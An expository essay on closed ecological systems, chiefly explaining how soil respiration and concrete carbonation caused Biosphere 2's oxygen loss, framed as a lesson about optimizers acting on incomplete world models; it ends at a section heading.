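# What closed ecological system experiments teach about optimizing poorly modelled systems

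## Closed ecological systems and why they punish errors quickly

A closed ecological system is a sealed habitat in which living things, usually helped by machines, recycle the air, water and nutrients they depend on. Energy and information cross its boundary, but almost no matter does. Interest in building such habitats grew out of space flight. A short mission can carry its food and water and store or jettison its waste, but a long voyage would gain from recycling, possibly with green plants to take up the carbon dioxide (Salisbury, Gitelson and Lisovsky, 1997, *Bios-3*). Ecologists also wanted these habitats as small worlds whose contents they could count. Both groups had to run a system they only partly understood. Because the habitat was sealed, the effects of a mistaken prediction stayed inside and showed up in the air, the water or the harvest.

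Morowitz, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *Closure as a scientific concept and its application to ecosystem ecology*, take the idea of closure from thermodynamics, which distinguishes walls that stop both heat and matter from walls that stop only matter. They imagine a mouse enclosed by walls that stop both. It uses up the oxygen and dies, microbes decompose the body until they run out of food, and over millennia or longer the contents drift towards a mixture of small molecules such as carbon dioxide, water, methane and nitrogen. Life needs a flow of energy, so a habitat closed to matter can last only if light or electricity can enter. Earth is nearly closed in this way. Sunlight comes in and heat goes out, while the cosmic debris that arrives and the hydrogen and helium that escape are negligible relative to the planet's mass.

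Artificial systems are less completely closed, to varying degrees. Material closure is the degree to which a system keeps matter from entering or leaving. For air, the usual measure is the leak rate, which is the share of the enclosed air exchanged with outside air per day or per year. Dempster (2008), in *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties*, stresses that this rate counts exchange, not just outward loss. Biosphere 2, a large glass structure in Arizona, leaked less than 10 per cent a year, while earlier facilities leaked between 1 and 10 per cent a day. Half of the original air is gone within a week at 10 per cent a day, compared with almost seven years at 10 per cent a year. The leak rate does not cover food and solid waste, though. The crews of BIOS-3, a Siberian facility, brought in dried meat and sent out most of their excrement, so its air and water loops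 were much more nearly closed than its nutrient loop.

### One reaction in two directions

Most of the traffic of gases in a closed ecological system runs along a single reaction:

CO2 + H2O ⇌ CH2O + O2

The reaction from left to right is photosynthesis. Plants and algae use light to combine carbon dioxide and water into carbohydrate (CH2O stands for one unit of it) and release oxygen. The reverse reaction is respiration, in which people, animals, soil microbes and the plants themselves break down carbohydrate for energy. The two gases replace each other roughly molecule for molecule. Real organisms depart slightly from this ratio, but Dempster treats the difference as too small to matter for the air as a whole. So if respiration outpaces photosynthesis enough to add 1,000 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide to the air, it should remove about 1,000 ppm of oxygen, or 0.1 percentage points.

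Photosynthesis and respiration can be out of balance for short periods, as they are every night, but they must balance over months and years because a lasting surplus of either one depletes some store. If respiration keeps exceeding photosynthesis, organic matter in the soil turns into carbon dioxide and oxygen is depleted. If photosynthesis keeps exceeding respiration, carbon builds up in wood and leaves until the plants have too little carbon dioxide to grow.

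The same holds for every other substance in circulation. According to *Synthetic Ecosystems* (Solé, Maull and colleagues, 2024), the organisms inside must between them carry out every step of every cycle, and a compound that none of them can process takes its atoms out of use. A system that reaches balance may also fail to keep it. *Synthetic Ecosystems* describes a small mathematical model of BIOS-3 whose four variables are oxygen, carbon dioxide and two kinds of plant. The equations have a point at which everything balances, but it is unstable, so a small disturbance grows and someone has to adjust the system. The model is very coarse, but this result is consistent with the history of BIOS-3, which ran for months at a time with people managing it.

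Closed systems can last a long time without anyone managing them. In the late 1960s the biologist Clair Folsome, at the University of Hawaii, began sealing seawater, sand, algae, microbes and air into flasks of one to five litres. *Using a Closed Ecological System to Study Earth's Biosphere* (Nelson, Burgess and colleagues, 1993) reports that some flasks he sealed in 1968 were still alive a quarter of a century later. The flasks needed steady light and organisms with a sufficient variety of metabolisms at the start. But a flask can settle into any state that its microbes tolerate, while a human crew needs the air to stay within narrow limits the whole time.

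### The four projects

Yevgeny Shepelev became the first person to live for a day on air and water from a biological system when he shut himself in with about 30 litres of the green alga *Chlorella* in Moscow in 1961. Algae proved to be poor food, and by 1966 the field had split over what to do next. One camp wanted a few species, chosen for their yield and kept under tight engineering control. The other, around the ecologist H. T. Odum, wanted many species and expected them to organize themselves, arguing that natural selection had already done the miniaturizing. Three of the four projects below belong broadly to the first camp, and Biosphere 2 to the second.

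BIOS-3 is a sealed facility of 315 cubic metres at the Institute of Biophysics in Krasnoyarsk, Siberia. Its purpose was to regenerate the air and water and grow much of the food for a crew in space. Crews of two or three people lived in it for up to six months at a time. Morowitz and colleagues date most of these stays to between 1970 and 1982, while Salisbury and colleagues say the work began in 1972.

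Space Biospheres Ventures, a private company, began developing Biosphere 2 near Oracle, Arizona, in 1984. The sealed structure covers 1.27 hectares and encloses between 180,000 and 200,000 cubic metres, with a rainforest, a savannah, a desert, a marsh, an ocean with a coral reef, a farm and living quarters. Eight people lived inside from September 1991 to September 1993, and seven more from March to September 1994. The founders wanted a laboratory for studying the processes of Earth's biosphere and a first step towards long-term settlements in space.

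MELiSSA, the Micro-Ecological Life Support System Alternative, is a programme that European countries have funded through the European Space Agency for more than three decades. Its pilot plant in Spain connects compartments of microbes and plants that live on one another's waste. The aim is to turn waste back into oxygen, drinking water and food. People have not lived in the loop. De Micco, Amitrano and colleagues (2023) point out in *Plant and microbial science and technology as cornerstones to Bioregenerative Life Support* that the agency has no integrated test facility of its own that could house a crew.

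Lunar Palace 1 is the Chinese counterpart, built to develop life support for a crew at an outpost beyond Earth. De Micco and colleagues count it, with BIOS-3 and Biosphere 2, among the large ground-based facilities that have tested closed-loop life support with people inside.

### Buffers and residence time

A buffer is a store large enough to absorb an imbalance for a time without a dangerous change in concentration. How long a given store will serve depends on how fast material moves through it, and the standard measure of that is the residence time, the average time that a substance stays in the store:

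residence time = amount stored ÷ flow through the store

If a bathtub holds 150 litres and 10 litres a minute run in and out, water stays in it for an average of 15 minutes, which is its residence time. At a concentration of 1,500 ppm, about four times that of the outside air at the time, Biosphere 2's entire atmosphere held only about 100 kilograms of carbon as carbon dioxide. The carbon's average residence time was one to four days, so between 25 and 100 kilograms must have passed through the atmosphere daily.

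In a later review, *Some Ecological and Human Lessons of Biosphere 2* (2018), Mark Nelson, a member of the first crew, compares such figures with those for Earth. The table below gives his estimates and the volume of air above each square metre of soil, which comes from *Earth Applications of Closed Ecological Systems* (Nelson, Allen and colleagues, 2003).

| | Earth | Biosphere 2 |
|---|---|---|
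| Carbon in living matter : carbon in the air | 1 : 1 | 100 : 1 |
| Carbon in soil : carbon in the air | 2 : 1 | 5,000 : 1 |
| Residence time of carbon in the air | 3 years | 1–4 days |
| Air per square metre of soil | 29,000 m³ | 29 m³ |
| Residence time of water vapour in the air | 9 days | about 4 hours |
| Residence time of water in ocean and marsh | 3,000–3,200 years | about 3.2 years |
| Residence time of water in soil | 30–60 days | about 60 days |

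These are rounded estimates, and the carbon ratios assume 350 ppm of carbon dioxide on Earth and 1,500 ppm in Biosphere 2. The contrast is too large for the rounding to matter. Microbes would have to oxidize half of Earth's soil carbon to double the carbon dioxide in its air, but only 0.02 per cent of the soil carbon in Biosphere 2 to do the same there.

Most of the difference comes from the shortage of air. Biosphere 2 had a thousandth as much air per square metre of soil as there is outdoors. That alone does not produce a ratio of 5,000 to 1, particularly as the air inside was richer in carbon dioxide. The remaining factor of about ten means that Biosphere 2's soil held roughly ten times as much organic carbon per square metre as average land on Earth. The builders had laid the soil as deep as five metres in places to give roots room to mature.

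The rows for water show that not everything runs faster in a small world. Water vapour passed through the air of Biosphere 2 about fifty times faster than it does through Earth's, and water passed through the ocean and marsh about a thousand times faster, but water stayed in the soil about as long as it does outdoors. The builders had greatly shrunk the air and the sea relative to the flows through them, while keeping the soil near its natural depth. Each store therefore has its own speed, and the same building can have a four-hour cycle in one place and a two-month cycle in another.

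Oxygen is the most important slow store in the same air. It makes up almost 21 per cent of the atmosphere, or 209,000 ppm, about 140 times the 1,500 ppm of carbon dioxide. Photosynthesis and respiration move the two gases in equal amounts, so if carbon dioxide had a residence time of one to four days, oxygen's must have been between about five months and a year and a half.

### The daily and the seasonal cycle of carbon dioxide

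Large flows through small buffers produce large swings, and in Biosphere 2 carbon dioxide rose and fell with the daily cycle of sunlight. After dawn, plants removed it from the air faster than everything else released it. After dusk, photosynthesis stopped but the soil and plants kept respiring, so the concentration rose until morning. Nelson puts the daily swing at 600 to 700 ppm. The earlier account by Nelson and colleagues, written while the crew was still inside, gives a usual range of 500 to 600 ppm and an extreme of 700 to 800 ppm. On either account, the concentration could change in a day by more than the total concentration in Earth's atmosphere at the time. The swing amounted to around 40 kilograms of carbon. It was so large partly because the whole building was in daylight or darkness at once, whereas on Earth it is always day somewhere.

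Carbon dioxide followed a seasonal cycle as well as a daily one. The site received less than a third as much sunlight in December 1991 as in June 1992, and the glass and steel frame let only 40 to 50 per cent of the sunlight through. Carbon dioxide averaged 2,466 ppm that December, with readings between 2,100 and 3,700 ppm. In June it averaged 1,060 ppm, with readings between 800 and 1,700 ppm. A run of cloudy days also raised the level noticeably.

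Winter carbon dioxide levels would have been higher if the crew had not intervened. They watered the desert early to wake its plants and kept the savannah growing through its intended dry season. They also cut back fast-growing vegetation and stored the cuttings where they would rot slowly, suspended most composting, and let the nights get colder to slow respiration. Between October and January, a chemical scrubber removed carbon dioxide equivalent to another 9,450 ppm, almost four times the December average. Adding those two numbers would not give the level for an unmanaged winter, since plants grow faster in air richer in carbon dioxide, but they do give a rough idea of how much the interventions affected the measured levels.

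Opening the system a little made much less difference. In December 1991 the operators replaced the tenth of the air that they had lost during seal tests, which lowered carbon dioxide by about 200 ppm, a third of its usual daily swing.

The designers had expected strong daily and seasonal cycles, based on their calculations and on trials in a sealed test module of 480 cubic metres. They had installed the scrubber for the dark months of the first years.

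### Finite buffers in general

The physicist Jean-Pierre Gazeau (2026) observes in *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* that a system can run out of a resource or out of capacity to deal with waste, and that neither is always more urgent. A person can survive for weeks without food and for days or weeks without working kidneys, but dies sooner without oxygen. The buffer with the shortest reserve time sets the limit, where reserve time is the distance to a critical level divided by the net rate at which the system is approaching it.

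Reserve time is calculated from the imbalance between inflow and outflow, whereas residence time is calculated from the whole flow. Suppose Biosphere 2 had lost all light and respiration had continued at its usual night-time rate, adding about 600 ppm of carbon dioxide every twelve hours. Carbon dioxide would have risen by 3,000 ppm, about the gap between the lowest summer reading and the highest winter one, in two and a half days. The same respiration would have needed more than seven weeks, about twenty times as long, to lower oxygen from 20.9 to 14.5 per cent, the level at which doctors later had oxygen added.

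Gazeau then builds a minimal model. Let N be the level of activity in a system (a population, say, or an economy) and W the stock of harmful waste. Activity produces waste at a rate b per unit, and some natural or technical process P removes it:

dW/dt = bN − P(W), where P(W) = Pmax × W ÷ (K + W)

Removal speeds up as waste accumulates, but it levels off and never quite reaches its maximum rate, Pmax. K is the amount of waste at which removal runs at half that rate. Activity grows while W is below a critical level and shrinks while W is above it.

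The model has two thresholds. Gazeau's worked example sets b at 1, Pmax at 10, K at 5 and the critical waste level at 8. If activity stays below about 6.15, waste settles at a level that still permits growth. Between 6.15 and 10, waste settles at a level too high for growth. At an activity of 8, for example, it settles at 20. Gazeau calls 6.15 the soft threshold because removal can still match production above it, even though the system can no longer grow. At the hard threshold of 10 and beyond, production equals or exceeds the maximum removal rate, and waste rises without end.

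Which of the two thresholds matters depends on feedback. If activity responds at once to the waste around it, Gazeau proves that the system always settles at the soft threshold after some damped oscillation, and can overshoot the hard one only briefly. It can stay beyond the hard threshold only if something keeps activity high regardless of the waste, or if activity responds late. Recycling raises both thresholds but doesn't remove them. Recovering 40 per cent of the waste stream raises them by two thirds, to about 10.3 and 16.7.

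The example also shows that a quick estimate can overstate the reserve time. If activity is held at 12 and waste starts at 2, the surplus over maximum removal is 2 units per unit of time and the margin is 6. Dividing the margin by the surplus gives a reserve time of 3, but the correct value is about 0.85. Removal runs far below its maximum when waste is low, so the stock initially grows by about 9 units per unit of time, not 2.

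Gazeau does not fit the model to Earth or to any sealed habitat, and he acknowledges that economists who study pollution had already derived similar thresholds in more general settings. The model is useful here for the terms it provides. He also assumes that whoever computes a reserve time knows all the flows in and out of the store.

### Optimizers, world models and unmodelled processes

In the cases that follow, an optimizer is a person, organisation or program that chooses the actions it predicts will score highest on some objective. It bases these predictions on its world model, a description of the system that may consist of equations, software or only a planner's ideas about it. An unmodelled process affects the outcome but is missing from the world model.

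Suppose a householder wants the lowest possible heating bill. She knows that warm air escapes through the gaps around her windows and doors, and that replacing it costs money. She compares a new boiler, a lower thermostat setting and sealant, finds that sealant saves the most for its price, and closes every gap. The bill falls, as she predicted. But by spring there is mould on the bedroom wall, because the draughts had also been removing moisture from cooking, washing and breathing. The householder is the optimizer, her picture of escaping heat is the world model, and the removal of moisture by draughts is the unmodelled process.

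A process is "unmodelled" if a particular model leaves it out. It may still be known to science and routinely included in someone else's model. Any surveyor could have told her about the damp, for example.

In Biosphere 2 the optimizers were the designers and managers, who chose the soils, the species, the volumes of air and later the daily interventions. Their world model consisted of calculations, simulations and experience from the test module. It included the daily and seasonal swings in carbon dioxide but not a steady fall in oxygen. By January 1992, four months after the doors closed, the oxygen concentration had dropped from almost 21 per cent to 18.

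## How Biosphere 2 lost its oxygen

Oxygen kept falling after that first winter, but more slowly. In *Atmospheric Dynamics and Bioregenerative Technologies in a Soil-Based Ecological Life Support System*, Nelson, Dempster and colleagues (1994) report a level of 16.04 per cent on 8 September 1992, just under a year after the crew went in. By mid-January 1993, 475 days after closure, it was about 14.4 per cent. Dempster puts the average loss over the whole period at about 140 ppm a day.

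The rate varied considerably around that average. Judging by the readings, oxygen fell by roughly 0.7 percentage points a month in the first four months, 0.25 points a month between January and September 1992, and 0.4 points a month over the following autumn and early winter. It fell fastest in the darker half of the year, as one would expect if weak photosynthesis was part of the cause. But it also fell through the summer, when the plants got the most light, so a shortage of light cannot have been the only cause.

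The crew suffered from the lack of oxygen. Nelson and colleagues calculate that at 16.04 per cent they were getting as much oxygen as people breathing normal air at an altitude of about 3,300 metres. By the same conversion, 14.4 per cent is equivalent to a little over 4,000 metres. A textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Living things survive within a specific range of environmental conditions*, describes people who were too tired to work and did not know why. In *A Geochemist in His Garden of Eden*, the geochemist Wally Broecker (2016) recalls speaking to two of the crew through a window in the late spring of 1992 and thinking that neither looked well.

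Hunger makes it harder to tell how much of the crew's exhaustion came from low oxygen. They ate about 2,100 calories a day in the first year while doing farm work, and Broecker blamed both the lack of food and the lack of oxygen. But he also reports that they felt better as soon as the managers added oxygen, and more food could not have worked that quickly. The Biosphere Foundation's *BIO2 Scientific and Engineering Accomplishments 1991-1993* (2014), an account by former crew members, states that nobody got sick in two years. This refers to colds and flu, which could not get through the seal, and the account leaves out the exhaustion.

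Broecker had come to Arizona because John Allen, the leader of the project, had shown him a graph of the oxygen record over dinner in New York. Broecker first thought that respiration was outpacing photosynthesis. Allen objected that the air would then have contained a lot of carbon dioxide, and it did not. Broecker's memoir, written more than twenty years later, is a better guide to the steps of the investigation than to the figures, some of which are wrong. For instance, it gives oxygen as nearly 19 per cent in May 1992, when it had already reached 18 in January.

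### Two theories about the soil

The loss was still unexplained on 27 January 1993, when crew member Taber MacCallum wrote to an internet discussion group on space, "We don't know where all the oxygen has gone." In the message, *Biosphere 2 Oxygen and other Questions* (MacCallum, 1993), he put the missing amount at 12,000 kilograms.

A leak could not have caused the oxygen loss, because the air outside contained more oxygen than the air inside, and any exchange would have raised the level. Dempster (1993), in *Biosphere 2*, took the low leak rate as further evidence that something inside was responsible.

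MacCallum described two leading theories. In the first, oxygen was combining with minerals such as reduced iron, much as it does when iron rusts. Nelson and colleagues list other substances that might have reacted with oxygen, including iron pyrite and ammonia. The mineral theory leaves no missing carbon dioxide to explain, because rusting uses oxygen without releasing carbon dioxide. In the second theory, microbes were respiring organic matter in the soil, and the carbon dioxide they released was turning into calcium carbonate, the main constituent of limestone, before it could build up in the air. MacCallum thought the soil had plenty of the necessary ingredients but was unsure that it had the right conditions.

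Both theories placed the whole process in the soil, because he could think of nowhere else "big enough to hide 12,000 Kg of O2". Biosphere 2 contained some 30 million kilograms of soil, so the missing oxygen would have added only 0.04 per cent to its weight. The reasoning is sensible, but it merges two questions that turned out to have different answers: what had used up the oxygen, and where the carbon had gone. Using up the oxygen required a large amount of material that reacts with it, and the soil was the obvious candidate. But the carbon could have gone into anything that reacts with carbon dioxide, and the building contained another large mass of material that does.

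The team was running experiments on similar soil in small chambers and studying carbon and oxygen isotopes. The chambers could test both theories, which predicted that oxygen in a sealed chamber of soil would fall without a matching rise in carbon dioxide. If carbon dioxide rose as much as oxygen fell, that would be evidence against both theories, and the team would have to look outside the soil for an explanation.

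MacCallum also wrote that the designers had expected a surplus of carbon dioxide in winter and foreseen a possible shortage in summer, when they planned to release what the scrubber had stored. They had thought it unnecessary to install either of two established systems for recovering oxygen from carbon dioxide, Sabatier and Bosch. MacCallum doubted that these would have helped much, since the air contained so little carbon dioxide. At 3,500 ppm, converting all of it would have raised oxygen by only about a third of a percentage point.

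### The mass balance

A mass balance accounts for every input, output and store of a substance. If it does not add up, that suggests a process has been left out. Oxygen in Biosphere 2 fell from 20.9 to 14.4 per cent, a drop of 6.5 percentage points, or 65,000 ppm. If respiration had used all of that oxygen, it should have released about 65,000 ppm of carbon dioxide. But the air held only about 3,500 ppm of carbon dioxide in late January 1993, up from about 350 ppm at closure. MacCallum estimated that the carbon dioxide removed by the scrubber accounted for about a fifth of the oxygen deficit.

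| | Amount (ppm of the air) | Share of the oxygen lost |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen lost, and so carbon dioxide expected | 65,000 | 100% |
| Rise in carbon dioxide in the air | about 3,150 | 5% |
| Carbon dioxide removed by the scrubber | about 13,000 | 20% |
| Carbon dioxide unaccounted for | about 49,000 | 75% |

Using the Biosphere Foundation's winter peak of 4,500 ppm would raise the air's share only from 5 per cent to 6. The estimate for the scrubber agrees with an earlier one by Nelson and colleagues. Oxygen had fallen by 4.9 points by September 1992, and they attributed about 0.9 points of that, just under a fifth, to the scrubber.

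MacCallum's figure of 12,000 kilograms is also about right. Nelson and colleagues equate 53,000 moles of carbon dioxide with 9,450 ppm, so the whole atmosphere contained about 5.6 million moles of gas. The oxygen lost was 6.5 per cent of that, or 365,000 moles, which weighs 11,700 kilograms at 32 grams a mole. His figure was therefore the entire oxygen deficit, including the fifth that he could explain. The part he could not explain corresponds to about 275,000 moles of carbon dioxide, which also weighs about 12,000 kilograms, but only by coincidence, because a molecule of carbon dioxide is heavier than one of oxygen.

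The percentages slightly understate the loss. Because no equal volume of carbon dioxide replaced the lost oxygen, the total volume of air shrank, and nitrogen made up a larger share of what was left. Correcting for this shrinkage raises the oxygen loss from 6.5 to about 7.5 per cent of the original air, so the unexplained part of the loss was, if anything, larger than the table suggests.

The same arithmetic shows how little organic matter had to decay. Respiration that uses 365,000 moles of oxygen consumes about 4,400 kilograms of carbon. The soil contained an estimated 540,000 kilograms of organic carbon, so the microbes could have removed almost a third of the oxygen in the building by consuming less than 1 per cent of their food. (The soil must have lost somewhat more than 4,400 kilograms, because growing plants were moving carbon into leaves and wood at the same time.)

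Measurements of the farm soil are consistent with a loss of this size. *Soil in the agricultural area of Biosphere 2 (1991-1993)* (Silverstone et al., 1999) reports that organic matter declined by 0.2 to 1.4 per cent a year, and the calculation above needs about 0.6 per cent. This is only rough support, since the range is wide and the farm held about a sixth of the building's soil by volume. Losses this small do suggest that nobody could have found the answer by looking for a conspicuous decline in organic matter.

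### Where the carbon went

Back in New York, Broecker offered the problem to his new graduate student, Jeff Severinghaus, as a project for Saturday afternoons. They started with the farm soil, which was a metre deep and contained 3 per cent organic matter throughout. The soil layer of ordinary farmland averages about 20 centimetres. At Severinghaus's request, MacCallum sampled the air at the base of the soil and found no oxygen, which meant that something was using it up faster than fresh air could seep in. The cause could have been microbes or rusting minerals. Microbes were more likely because they had so much organic matter to feed on, but the carbon dioxide they would have produced was still missing.

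Many months passed before Severinghaus's father John, a physiologist who studied high altitudes, suggested the concrete. To make cement, manufacturers heat limestone until it gives off its carbon dioxide. Hardened concrete contains calcium hydroxide, which slowly takes carbon dioxide back from the air in a reaction called carbonation:

Ca(OH)2 + CO2 → CaCO3 + H2O

The reaction produces calcium carbonate and water. Civil engineers know it well because the strong alkalinity of fresh concrete protects the steel bars inside from corrosion, and carbonation gradually removes that protection. In outdoor air it is so slow that few people other than engineers have reason to think about it.

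To test the idea, MacCallum drilled cores from concrete inside the building, and Severinghaus took similar samples outside. Severinghaus treated both sets with phenolphthalein, a dye that turns pink on alkaline concrete and stays colourless where carbonation has occurred. The carbonated layer was about a centimetre deep inside the building and about a millimetre deep outside. Broecker attributes the difference to the humidity and high carbon dioxide of the air inside. Severinghaus then calculated how much concrete was exposed to that air and found that its uptake accounted for the missing gas.

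Carbon isotopes provided further evidence. Carbon has two stable forms, carbon-12 and the slightly heavier carbon-13. Plants take up carbon-12 a little more readily, so organic matter and the carbon dioxide that microbes produce from it contain less carbon-13 than ordinary limestone does. When concrete absorbs this gas, the carbonate that forms is also low in carbon-13, so an analyst can distinguish it from any limestone in the original mix and estimate how much gas the concrete has absorbed. The mineral theory does not predict such carbonate, because rusting iron produces no carbon dioxide.

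From isotope changes in the structural concrete, Severinghaus calculated that it absorbed 0.23 to 0.31 grams of carbon dioxide per square metre per hour. Engel and Odum (1999) report these figures in a later modelling study, *Simulation of community metabolism and atmospheric carbon dioxide and oxygen concentrations*. At these rates, concrete with the same area as the building's ground, which they put at 9,124 square metres, would absorb between 24,000 and 32,000 kilograms over 475 days, at least twice the 12,000 that the mass balance requires. This total is rough, because the ground area is only a stand-in for the area of exposed concrete, and uptake probably slowed in summer, when the air held less carbon dioxide. The isotope rates therefore show that the concrete could absorb enough, while Severinghaus's separate calculation from the area of exposed concrete is the evidence that it absorbed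 about the right amount.

Severinghaus and colleagues published the explanation in *Oxygen Loss in Biosphere 2* in January 1994, four months after the crew came out. Soil microbes breaking down organic matter had used oxygen faster than the plants could replace it, and the concrete had absorbed most of the resulting carbon dioxide. MacCallum's second theory was right about the respiration and the calcium carbonate, but wrong about where the carbonate was.

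### Did the concrete absorb the oxygen?

A shorter version of the story has the concrete absorbing the oxygen itself. *Bioview Magazine*, for example, blames the loss on "slowly curing concrete" and leaves out the soil. But carbonation uses no oxygen gas. A block of concrete in a sealed box of pure oxygen would have no carbon dioxide to react with, and the oxygen would stay where it was. In Biosphere 2, the oxygen disappeared in the first of two reactions:

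CH2O + O2 → CO2 + H2O

Ca(OH)2 + CO2 → CaCO3 + H2O

Added together, they give:

CH2O + O2 + Ca(OH)2 → CaCO3 + 2 H2O

One process releases carbon dioxide and the other absorbs it, so in the air alone the two look like a single process that consumes oxygen and releases no carbon dioxide. Grant Hawkins, who later added soil and concrete to a computer simulation of Biosphere 2, points out that an unknown consumer of oxygen was therefore the obvious hypothesis. Both processes were more active than anyone had expected.

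The designers could have addressed the cause of the oxygen loss by using soil with less organic matter for microbes to break down. Sealing the concrete with an impermeable coating would have left the carbon dioxide in the air, but oxygen would still have fallen, perhaps a little more slowly because extra carbon dioxide speeds up plant growth.

The concrete did a different kind of harm by putting carbon dioxide out of the plants' reach, when they could have turned some of it back into oxygen in brighter weather. Dempster describes the "missing oxygen" as trapped in the concrete, which is reasonable as long as the reader remembers that it arrived as carbon dioxide.

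The concrete also protected the crew, because it absorbed nearly four times as much carbon dioxide as the scrubber. Broecker calls Allen "a lucky man" for having had this protection without knowing it. According to MacCallum, health problems begin when carbon dioxide reaches roughly 9,000 to 11,000 ppm. With the scrubber but without the concrete, it would have risen by an average of about 110 ppm a day and reached that range in about three months. Faster plant growth would have delayed this somewhat, but oxygen was disappearing much faster than average in those first months, which would have hastened it.

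The concrete kept carbon dioxide from building up, which also removed the most obvious warning. Carbon dioxide was the gas the designers had worried about, and it stayed within a range they could regard as normal seasonal variation. According to MacCallum's figures for the summer of 1992, it held fairly steady at about 1,200 ppm, as it would if photosynthesis and respiration were in balance, while oxygen fell by 2,600 ppm a month. If carbon dioxide had risen by as much as oxygen fell, it would have more than tripled in the first month, and the managers would have known that respiration was too high and by how much. Instead they had only the oxygen record, which showed that something was wrong but didn't identify the cause.

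### What the simulations add

Engel worked with H. T. Odum, who had argued for self-organizing habitats, to test whether ordinary ecological processes could reproduce the whole record. They wrote a set of equations for each biome, with terms for light, photosynthesis, respiration and simplified carbonate chemistry, and joined the biomes through their shared air. In the combined model, oxygen fell to 15.2 per cent after 480 days, compared with an observed level they give as 14.2 per cent. The model therefore reproduced about 85 per cent of the fall, or 5.7 of the 6.7 percentage points.

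Engel and Odum calibrated the model after the event, with data from the building itself. They estimated how much carbon dioxide the concrete absorbed from the gap between the fall in oxygen and the rise in carbon dioxide, and they included the scrubber's share in that estimate. The model therefore assumes the concrete explanation and is not independent evidence for it. But the result is more than curve-fitting, because many of the other rates had not been measured inside and came from similar ecosystems outdoors. With plants and soils behaving much as they do elsewhere, and something to absorb the carbon, the model produced most of the decline in oxygen.

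The model is more useful for comparing one design with another. In a simulation of the rainforest alone, oxygen fell from 21 to 18 per cent in the first six months, mainly because of soil respiration. When Engel and Odum then switched off the absorption of carbon dioxide by concrete and other chalky materials, carbon dioxide peaked at 10 per cent (100,000 ppm) in the third winter, about ten times the level at which MacCallum thought health problems begin. A single biome is a poor guide to the whole building, but the mass balance leads to a similar conclusion. If the unexplained 49,000 ppm had stayed in the air, carbon dioxide would have exceeded 5 per cent by January 1993.

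In another run, they halved the organic matter in the farm soil. Respiration dropped below photosynthesis, so oxygen rose and carbon dioxide fell. The crops then ran short of carbon dioxide and grew enough to trigger a partial harvest only seven times in three years, compared with about twelve times a year in the original run. This suggests that the designers could have prevented the oxygen loss by using soil with less organic matter, but would have lost much of the food.

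The real choice was probably less stark. The simulated farm had its own air, whereas the real one shared its air with a rainforest, a savannah and a marsh, whose soils also released carbon dioxide. With poorer farm soil, the real crops would therefore have had more carbon dioxide than they had in the model. The simulated farm lost oxygen with the full amount of organic matter and gained it with half, so some amount in between should have kept oxygen near balance, at least for a while.

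The farm was one of several sources of the problem. Engel and Odum removed one part of the combined model at a time to see how the atmosphere changed. The farm accounted for 30 to 45 per cent of the variation in the air's composition, and the savannah and marsh together for 30 to 40 per cent. These estimates overlap, so they need not add up to 100. Over the long term, the savannah and marsh appeared to be net sources of carbon dioxide. The rainforest covered a fifth of the area and may have carried out half of all the photosynthesis and respiration, but in the long run it produced more oxygen than it used. By these results, Broecker's account is too narrow because it concentrates on the farm soil.

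Engel and Odum used a smaller model with sensor readings taken every fifteen minutes in January and February 1995, after both crews had left. They estimated photosynthesis and respiration from the changes in oxygen, calculated how much these should have changed carbon dioxide, and attributed the difference between the expected and measured changes to absorption. The average absorption rate was 0.2 grams per square metre per hour, close to the isotope figures. This is weak evidence on its own, because the monthly averages were 0.51 in January and minus 0.2 in February, the oxygen sensors were noisy, and about 17 per cent of the data had to be discarded.

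If the average is roughly right, absorption by the concrete accounted for only 7.3 per cent of the fall in carbon dioxide during an average day, and photosynthesis for nearly all the rest. The concrete's effect would therefore have been very hard to spot in the daily graphs the managers were watching. It mattered because the concrete absorbed carbon dioxide day and night in every season and released little of the carbon.

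### Why the designers chose rich soil

The designers did not initially plan to use soil on the farm. Their consultants at the University of Arizona began by testing hydroponics, in which plants grow in a nutrient solution, and aeroponics, in which the roots hang in a nutrient mist. BIOS-3 had already fed its crews partly on hydroponic crops. The team then switched to soil, and Nelson and colleagues give good reasons for the change.

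A hydroponic farm needs chemical nutrients, which would be hard to manufacture on another planet, and the crew would still need a way to handle waste. With soil, they could compost crop residues and manure, treat sewage in a constructed marsh and return the nutrients to the fields. This would take far less energy than burning the waste or oxidizing it under pressure. Many farming systems had kept soil fertile for generations, but no known hydroponic system had lasted without outside supplies.

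Soil could also clean the air. Paint, plastics, machines, plants and people all give off trace gases, which might have built up to toxic levels in a tightly sealed building. Spacecraft had already had such problems. Soil microbes can break down a wide range of these gases, so the builders put air inlets under the farm so that fans could push the building's entire atmosphere up through the soil in about a day. The crew never needed the fans. Analysts found about 130 trace gases in the first ten months, but at safe levels, possibly because enough air was seeping through the soil without the fans.

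The designers expected soil to increase the system's "buffering capacities" and improve its stability. It probably did so for nutrients and trace gases, but it made oxygen levels less stable because it put an enormous supply of food for microbes beside a small volume of air. The microbial activity that the designers valued for breaking down waste and contaminants also used up the oxygen.

These reasons explain why Biosphere 2 had soil, but not why the soil contained so much organic matter. According to the Biosphere Foundation, the trees and other plants needed a source of carbon for long-term growth. The designers had planned for about a hundred years of research, and they planted the rainforest at less than a tenth of the biomass they expected it to reach. The air held so little carbon that almost all the carbon for the remaining growth would have to come from the soil, which would release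 it as carbon dioxide for the leaves to absorb.

The designers expected the soil to release carbon dioxide, but their plan also required the plants to take up the gas about as fast as the soil microbes released it, and nothing in the design ensured that they would. The microbes could release carbon dioxide in the dark, while the young plants needed sunlight to absorb it. Sunlight was already scarce under the glass, and two unusually cloudy winters reduced it further. The concrete then began to absorb carbon dioxide that the plants were supposed to use.

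According to the Macmillan chapter, some scientists warned beforehand that organic-rich soil would give the microbes too much fuel and raise carbon dioxide sharply, but the project overruled them. The chapter does not name these scientists or say how thoroughly they had worked out the problem, and the warning it reports mentions carbon dioxide but not oxygen. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that the designers ignored a correct forecast. The critics were right about the microbes, but because the concrete kept carbon dioxide down, anyone who checked their prediction against the first winter's readings could have thought they were wrong.

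The soil grew crops largely as the designers wanted. According to the Biosphere Foundation, the half-acre farm produced about 80 per cent of the food for the crew and their animals over the two years, without chemical fertilizer or toxic pesticides. At the end, Silverstone and colleagues found that the soil could still support crops, although salt had built up in one plot and the rice paddy had lost nitrogen. The crew cultivated only the top layer to disturb the microbes less, but most of the organic matter lay deeper, and they had no practical way to remove it while the eight of them were living on the harvest.

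Dempster describes the excess of respiration over photosynthesis as transitory, and over a century it might have been, because the easily digested organic matter would have run down while the trees grew and took up more carbon each year. But the crew had to breathe the air during the first two years, when the soil held the most of this matter and the trees were smallest.

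## Four ways a model can be incomplete

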